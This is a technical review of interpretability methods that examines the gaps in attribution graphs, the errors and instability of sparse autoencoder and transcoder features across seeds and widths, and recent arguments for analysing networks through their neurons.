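*DifFRACT* provides a more controlled test, though in a model that generates images. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red along with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three. Across eight prompts, suppressing features from the attribution graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for features that were usually active at the same time as the red one. That difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the other features.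 When the prompt asked for a blue strawberry, however, suppressing the graph's features destroyed the fruit in all 30 images.

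## How much of the computation does a traced path leave out?

The path from green to Granny Smith relies on an error node at the step where the Granny Smith feature first appears. Every tracing method has gaps. Researchers can narrow some of them by training larger or better dictionaries, but others come from the design of the method, and more training would not remove them.

### Small errors add up

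A replacement for a network's MLP blocks can look accurate in each layer and still change the network's answer when researchers use it in all layers at once. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* tested this on CLIP with 32-pixel patches. Its cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) explained about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. The table gives CLIP's accuracy as CLTs replaced more MLP blocks for all tokens, starting from the end of the network.

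| Layers replaced (of 0 to 11) | ImageNet, 100 classes | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 61.7% |
| 10 to 11 | 80.6% | 61.2% |
| 7 to 11 | 80.4% | 62.1% |
| 3 to 11 | 75.4% | 54.8% |
| 0 to 11 | 68.9% | 51.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the CLTs did worst in layers 7 to 9, where they explained about 86% of the variance, yet replacing layers 7 to 11 did not lower the score. Also replacing layers 0 to 2, which were among the best reconstructed, lowered it by another 3.7 points. Errors in early layers pass through more of the network. Each encoder was also trained on the original network's activations, but in the replacement model it receives vectors that earlier replacements have already altered.

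Per-layer transcoders lost nearly as much accuracy, so the cross-layer design did not cause the loss. The loss depends on the model and the training. In a version of CLIP with 16-pixel patches, JumpReLU CLTs in every layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%. The researchers suspect that smaller patches are easier because each token has less to represent.

Attribution graphs on language models avoid this build-up by adding the error back at every layer, but the errors then appear as nodes in the graph. In one representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or prompt tokens, and the rest from error nodes. Only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node. The second figure is lower because errors can enter at every step. If 80% of the input at each step is explained,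 64% is explained over two steps and 41% over four. With per-layer transcoders, which tend to produce longer paths, the two figures for the same prompt were 78% and 37%.

The errors can also be largest on the inputs researchers most want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a prompt that asked for malware in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. A CLT is likely to do poorly on unfamiliar text like this.

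### What the error contains

If the error consists of features that the dictionary was too small to include, a larger dictionary should reduce it. Suppose an activation is $x = 3d_1 + 2d_2$, with the two directions at right angles, and the SAE has learned only $d_1$. The error is $2d_2$, which a fixed linear map can calculate by projecting $x$ onto $d_2$. If the SAE instead activates the wrong feature, the error depends on whether a score crossed a threshold, so no linear map can reproduce it exactly.

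In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into a part that a linear map could predict from the activations and a nonlinear remainder. On held-out activations, the best linear map they fitted predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, wider SAEs had smaller errors, but nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part. The nonlinear part stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features did.

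The nonlinear part of the SAE's error contains information that affects the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the SAE's output, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. A slower method of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the SAE's one-step encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

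It is less clear what the nonlinear part contains. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original SAE missed, but they are small. Some of the nonlinear part also depends on the original SAE's output, so it may reflect errors introduced by that SAE more than computation in the model.

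Another worry was that SAE errors are unusually damaging. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction hurt predictions more than a random change of the same size. Engels and colleagues recount that later work did not find this extra harm when it compared SAE errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another, so random changes may have been too mild a comparison.

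Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features per layer in their CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. Their main CLT left 27% of the variance unexplained. Halving that would take about 76 times as many features per layer if the trend continued. However, they varied the number of features per layer only fourfold, and the trend would level off sooner if CLTs have a nonlinear error like that of SAEs.

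### Concepts that form curves

An SAE describes every activation as a sum of directions, but some concepts have a natural order that a single direction cannot represent. For example, turning a line by 180 degrees brings it back to its original orientation, so a circle represents orientation better than a scale from low to high. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama.

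An SAE can still approximate a circle by tiling it, with each feature covering a short arc. Suppose $N$ features point to evenly spaced places on a circle of radius 1, and only the nearest one is active, at its best strength. The average share of variance left unexplained is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}.$$

This is 18% for four features, 5% for eight and 0.6% for 24. The circle has only two dimensions, but a rule that favours few active features also favours dividing the circle into many arcs, each with its own feature.

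*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates the effect with SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle. A manifold is a curved shape such as a circle or the surface of a ball. The paper warns that an SAE may keep reducing its error by cutting common manifolds into smaller tiles instead of representing rarer features. A much larger dictionary might contain many more features for slightly different orientations and still have none for an uncommon object.

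Tiling in real models is less regular. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds many curved structures in a language model and plots how strongly each SAE feature responds to each value of a concept. The features split some stretches of a curve more finely than necessary and overlap on others. Ablating one of several overlapping features may change little, even though the model depends on the concept.

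The curve features in the second layer of ViT-Base also seem to divide up orientation, each covering its own range of angles. If the classifier represents orientation as a circle and later rotates that circle, a traced path would show that one rotation as many separate arrows, one for each feature.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, treats this mainly as a loss of simplicity, because the tiles can describe the mechanism accurately but there are more of them to understand. After training, researchers can also look for groups of features that tile the same shape, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes a way to find them without labels. The straight-line assumption may also fit most of what a model represents. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activations could predict the activations' squared length almost perfectly,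 as they would expect if activations were sums of many one-dimensional features, though this result does not rule out some curved concepts.

### Where attention looks

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed and don't explain them. Training a better transcoder doesn't help, because transcoders replace only MLP blocks. Sometimes those patterns are central to the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answered B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question and to a feature active after the correct option, but did not explain how the model had picked out 1945. Their experiments on the model showed that three features for correct answers played a crucial role, but they could only guess how those features directed attention. They write that in many cases this limitation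 makes their graphs "essentially useless".

Image classifiers have the same gap, and the residual replacement model adds another by averaging each feature over all tokens, which discards its position. The wheel node could have the same value whether the wheels are below a car body or scattered across the sky, although only the first arrangement looks like a car. Keeping a node for each patch would preserve the positions but make the graph far larger.

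Holding attention fixed matters less when the model gathers its information early. Lindsey and colleagues often saw graphs in which earlier tokens had nodes only in the early layers, while the final token had nodes throughout. This suggests that much of the later work happened on the final token, where transcoders can follow it.

Breaking attention scores into pairs of features, as in the "Aunt Sally" example, recovers some of the computation that a traced path leaves out. Draye and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 in a way that made attention easier to trace. In the retrained model, accounting for 90% of an average arrow in an attribution graph took 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they had to examine five heads instead of more than forty, and the time to compute a graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

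### The right answer by another route

Different computations can produce the same output, so a transcoder could match an MLP block's output exactly and still compute it differently. An SAE does not have this problem, because it describes the activations and does not reproduce the computation.

Olah built a small example from a network that calculates absolute values. The network uses two neurons for each input number, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and handles each number separately. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a new feature for that input, because it could then use one active feature instead of three. A graph built from this transcoder would suggest that the network had memorised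 the repeated input, although the network processes it in the same way as any other.

Olah proposes matching the Jacobian as well, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature makes the three outputs depend on one another, so a penalty on differences between the two Jacobians discourages the feature, and in this example removed it. Olah warns that a real network in superposition would have a blurred Jacobian, which a transcoder should not copy perfectly.

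A per-layer transcoder has to match the network after every MLP block, which limits how differently it can compute the result. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom because one feature can write to many layers. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* that the usual training even rewards CLTs for taking shortcuts.

They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true", with 1 for true and −1 for false. The four neurons in the first layer are

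$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The first neuron gives 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise. The others work the same way. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It gives 1 only if both conditions hold.

A CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Its eight first-layer features worked like a lookup table, with four of them covering the four input combinations that make the statement true. Its graph would therefore run straight from the inputs to the answer, leaving out a step that the original network uses. When the connection between the layers is removed, the network can no longer produce the right answer. A per-layer transcoder did learn a second-layer feature that took the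 first layer's results as input.

Training favors the shortcut because one feature that writes to several layers adds less to the sparsity penalty than a separate feature for each layer. In a JumpReLU CLT, the penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. If a feature writes to four layers with a vector of length 1 each, the joined length is √4, or 2. Four separate features, each writing to one layer with a vector of length 1, would have a total length of 4. TopK limits only the number of active features, so extra decoder vectors don't count against the limit.

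One commenter objected that the lookup table only matters if it gives wrong predictions for new inputs, and suggested testing values between −1 and 1. The original network outputs 0.5 when $a = 0.5$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, but the CLT's training does not determine its output for that input. Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits could agree even on new inputs and still work differently.

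Lange and colleagues' evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced how the model predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing these features made the model answer "selling" instead. The CLT had no matching features, and its graph suggested pure memorisation. They acknowledge that they don't know the model's true mechanism, so it could be relying on memorisation.

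Zhuo and colleagues' results partly support the argument. Their CLT used more features in the early layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest, and early features had partly replaced those in the last layers. But the middle layers still had the most features, so a CLT does not necessarily put nearly all of them in the first layer. The simplest proposed fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the features were distributed.

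Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch by making the same changes in Claude's local replacement model and in the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the mismatch grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries made it slightly worse, so scale alone is unlikely to fix it. Their graphs were still informative about single connections, since the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of ablating the first.

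### How many prompts, and how much of each

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and it depends on their judgement of what counts as satisfying. They also chose the prompts, so the share does not estimate how often the method would work on everything people ask Claude. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes that captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

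Failing to find a feature is also hard to interpret. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have lacked features for the planned words. For the same reason, the paper says that finding no problem in a safety audit would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

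Later studies have reproduced many of the original findings on open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs. But their scores measure something different from that quarter. The 61.7% that Zhuo and colleagues reported in November 2026 includes all influence through features, even features nobody can interpret. They also used only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly, so the figure does not cover its mistakes.

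Even a successful graph loses detail when researchers make it small enough to read. The table compares four versions of one graph from Ameisen and colleagues, for a prompt that asks for an acronym. The last column shows the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining nodes explain.

| Nodes kept | Input explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The diagrams in the published case studies are smaller still. They leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the answer these diagrams explain.

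Even before pruning, attribution graphs leave out inactive features, but a feature can matter because something kept it inactive. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan would omit them. The researchers found these features by comparing that question with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", for whom they stayed active. This method depends on someone thinking of a suitable comparison. Similarly, a fish classifier might choose "fish" partly because scales suppressed a feature for snakes, and the graph would omit the snake feature.

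### From one input to the next

A circuit can account for all of the score on one photograph and none of it on another. Suppose a classifier's score for "fish" is the larger of two signals, one for fingers and one for scales. On a photograph where the finger signal is 5 and the scale signal is 3, the classifier gives 5. A circuit that contains only the finger path also gives 5, so its faithfulness is 1. On a photograph without a hand, where the finger signal is 0 and the scale signal is still 3, the classifier gives 3 and the circuit gives 0, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.

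Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. They hold the errors and attention patterns fixed at their values for one prompt. A larger CLT would reduce the errors, but the attention patterns would still change from prompt to prompt.

Looking for the same features in several graphs is not a reliable way to find a general mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the cross-layer transcoder grew. Two graphs can therefore share no features even if the model uses the same mechanism for both, so one mechanism can look like several.

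A label that fits some inputs can also fail on others. From examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues thought that one feature responded to sums ending in 5. When they tested it on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, they found that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The first label fit the examples but wrongly implied that the feature would respond to 2 + 3. Nobody can list every photograph a classifier might receive, so researchers have to choose test photographs that distinguish between the possible labels, such as fish without hands and hands without fish.

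## Would a different decomposition give a different account?

If the Granny Smith feature is a property of the classifier and not just of one SAE's training run, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Otherwise, another team could have traced a different path through the network for the same apple. Researchers have tested this by changing the SAE's random seed, its width and the network it was trained on. Others have studied the network's neurons directly, without an SAE.

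### The same data with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder row. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

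The matching rule is not very strict, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length. Training more SAEs did not much increase the share of features with a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these orphans were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict which passages activated the feature. The feature's closest match in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a second run would find the same feature.

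These results also matter for matching features across layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection used to test SAE Match started from the same random seed. Features with the same number in two layers therefore began with the same direction, which may be why some of them still matched after training.

How often features reappear across training runs depends heavily on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. The table compares three types of SAE with 16,384 features each.

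| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design gives the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. More training makes TopK features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

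Unstable features had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their being active less often, and the model's predictions still worsened less. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings more often, 39% of the time compared with 11% for stable features. A circuit that keeps only the features with the largest effects probably contains a smaller share of unstable features than the whole dictionary, but any particular node could still be unstable.

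Too little training data also makes features hard to reproduce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and automated description scores were sometimes higher with less data, so neither measure would have revealed that most features were still changing. The *Prisma* SAEs for CLIP were trained on about 65 million vectors, so it would be worth checking how many of their features reappear in a second training run.

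### A wider dictionary

A wider SAE often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The three features for "digital" in the acronym example look like an example of this. Splitting makes a graph longer but does little harm if someone notices that the pieces belong together.

Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

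The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents "lion" as $u + v$, where $u$ stands for "starts with L" and $v$ for the animal, both of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate features reconstruct this with a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing along $u + v$ reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Merging them loses nothing, because every "lion" starts with L. An L1 penalty is lower for the merged feature because the total strength is lower, and a penalty on the number of active features is lower because one feature is active instead of two.

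In an image classifier, a bicycle feature could absorb the wheel feature in the same way. The wheel feature would be active on cars and prams but not on bicycles. The graph for a bicycle photo would have no wheel node, and ablating the wheel feature would not change the output, even if the classifier relied on the wheels.

Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers cannot find the network's own units simply by training wider dictionaries until the features stop splitting. They trained a small SAE on the directions learned by a larger one and found that it could break features down further. For example, it might split a bicycle feature into wheels and metal tubes. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise this work as concluding that SAE features are not "canonical units of analysis", since they vary with the size of the dictionary. Width also makes the seed problem worse. Paulo and Belrose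 found less overlap between seeds as dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect more if larger SAEs were converging on a single true list of features.

### Features from an untrained network

An SAE can find describable features in networks that have learned nothing, both in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled one-layer model and in larger ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained TopK SAEs on the result. A language model described 100 features per SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions were similar in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, but the random version of the smallest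 model scored worse than the trained one.

An SAE can find features for single words in a random network because the network still turns the same word into the same vector every time, and its later layers, though random, pass on much of that information. When Heap and colleagues replaced each input word with fresh noise every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. An untrained vision transformer should likewise give green patches and grey patches different vectors, so a colour feature in an early layer is little evidence of what training has added.

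The result shows that good feature descriptions are not enough to conclude that the SAE has found what the network learned. It does not show that features from trained models are artefacts. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, while in the random models they remained tied to one or a few. A random network would also fail a causal test like the swap from Texas to California, because it has not learned any state capitals.

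Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 in 2026 and also measured feature stability. On the random network, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the automated descriptions could still score highly. Training a second SAE to check stability therefore reveals a failure that the description scores do not.

### Removing a feature and its match

Most of these tests compare directions in language models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects of features in two image models: DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from pictures and captions. Li ablated a feature, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the model's output changed for every token. Li then did the same for the feature's match in an SAE with another seed. If $\delta$ is the change caused by the original feature and $\delta'$ the change caused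 by its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

summed over 500 images that neither SAE had trained on. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the original change.

Each setting had five SAEs trained with L1 penalties and 2,560 matched pairs.

| Setting | Features in each SAE | Active per token | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
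|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

The matches are not accidental. No pair passed when Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In another control, which used SAEs trained on random vectors, one pair in 5,120 passed.

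The low figure for layer 6 may have more to do with its SAEs than with its depth, because those SAEs had far more active features than the others. At layer 11 of DINOv2, doubling the dictionary's width to 6,144 features lowered the share that passed from 70% to 41%.

In these three settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with cosines that high failed. To see why, compare what the two features add at the layer where the SAEs were trained. Suppose they have directions $d$ and $d'$, and strengths $z_t$ and $z'_t$ on token $t$. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

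$$\frac{\sum_t \|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2}{\sum_t z_t^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, and $r$ is the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. Li calls the result the layer error.

Two features can be equally strong overall ($r = 1$) and point in nearly the same direction ($c = 0.95$) but still exceed the 0.25 bound on layer error. If they are active on somewhat different patches, so that $\rho = 0.8$, the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.48, almost twice the bound. With the same $\rho$, even identical directions would leave an error of 0.40. If the features were instead active in exactly the same way, a cosine of 0.95 would give an error of only 0.10.

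The formula also shows how lenient the usual threshold is. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, when $r = c\rho$. The error can be as low as 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a cosine of 0.7 could be active on exactly the same patches and still have an error above 0.25.

Li introduced this measure after seeing the main results, but it also worked on new images. On the original test images, it wrongly predicted whether a pair would pass for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based only on the cosines of the decoder directions and encoder rows. Computing the measure doesn't require running the later layers. A few pairs are similar at the layer but differ at the output. On a third set of images, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451.

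Li could not determine whether matched features keep the same name, because object labels fit fewer than a tenth of the features. Of the 30 failed pairs in which both features had names, 29 shared the same name, so features with the same label may still differ in effect.

Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images (about a million tokens for DINOv2), repeated many times. Training on more images might raise the shares, given what Ghosh and colleagues found about small amounts of data.

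### Different features in the same space

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation of why features fail to reappear. The earlier dictionary had three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If a second SAE learns the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees, each direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none counts as shared. Yet both dictionaries cover the same plane, and if activity is spread evenly around it, neither is better. Two SAEs that tile a circle from different starting points would disagree in a similar way.

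They tested the idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered much of the plane itself. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own.

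However, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied far more than a plane. Their effective dimension, a measure of how widely the directions spread, was about 60% of the full space's dimension, compared with 80% for stable features. Two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance.

If an unstable feature only reflects a different choice of axes, a mixture of features from another SAE should be able to replace it. Li tested this on the image models by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. Of the 544 to 2,048 pairs without a close match in each setting, at most 11 passed the ablation test with this replacement. This may be because a fixed mixture can match any direction in a shared subspace but cannot always reproduce a feature's rule for when it is active. A recurring subspace is therefore some evidence that the SAEs describe the same activity, but it isn't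 enough to translate a path from one dictionary into another.

A practical remedy is to pool features from several runs and keep those that reappear most often. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE this way, and after brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

### The network's own neurons

Neurons avoid the seed problem within a given network, because everyone who opens the same weights file finds the same neurons. They also leave no reconstruction error. Researchers gave them up mainly because they seemed unreadable and because circuits built from them were too large. Several studies from 2026 dispute one or both of these reasons for language models.

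Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured the size of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on the verb-agreement task that Marks and colleagues had traced with SAE features. They found that earlier comparisons had often used the wrong neurons, taking the coordinates of an MLP block's output, which have no special status. Using the activations in the middle of the block instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The ViT-Base comparison, in which features did much better than neurons, appears to have the same weakness.

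A better gradient method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Llama's activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a number $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed when it computes gradients, so only $x$ varies, and it treats attention patterns and rescaling steps similarly. It needs one backward pass, where integrated gradients had used ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues checked this by ablation in the original model. They measured how few neurons a task needs, and a small circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can interpret.

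Cammarata's team addressed the naming problem in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates are far more optimistic than the ratings of neurons in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model.

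Cammarata warns against reading too much into the 90% figure, because it depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of the tools used to study them. The *Titanic* neuron often detects that the word "boat" is about to appear, but the tool didn't show this because it covered only earlier text. These corrections are reasonable, but someone who can keep broadening what counts as one thing will find fewer exceptions, as with the V shape proposed for cats and cars.

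Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make more specific predictions in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits involved. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though a neuron for Colorado also had a rare second use for tornadoes.

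An AI agent described each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so this comparison is fairly easy, and passages about Utah would test the description better. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed.

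Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire, and use this to answer three objections to using neurons as the unit of analysis. The first is that neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. By this measure, neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

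Another objection is that a network represents the same concept differently from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This is hard to reconcile with the drifting directions found using crosscoders, unless a layer can still use an old direction after the network has started to represent the same concept along a new one. On the objection that facts are spread over many neurons, Shone and Dunlap agree that it usually takes many changes to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so one can still work out how the model recalls it.

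### How many neurons does one token need?

The challenge to "already clean" so far concerns the number of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest model needed an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers.

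The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share of neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert tokens that resemble one another.

These numbers don't necessarily contradict the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues, because the tests differ. The verb circuit has to account for only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, while every other neuron keeps its average value over similar sentences. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve all of the model's predictions on ordinary text, with every other neuron set to zero.

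The count also does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because each of the 286,000 neurons could have one clear job. Someone could name every neuron and still have no human-readable account of even one prediction. The count therefore weakens the case for coverage more than the case for naming. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% directly.

The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the results from Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work, would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

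Neurons and SAE features may suit different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In ViT-Base, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. If Linsefors is right, researchers could interpret the MLP blocks neuron by neuron but would still need a learned dictionary for the residual stream. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a different unit, arguing that neither neurons nor SAE features are both accurate and stable across different texts.

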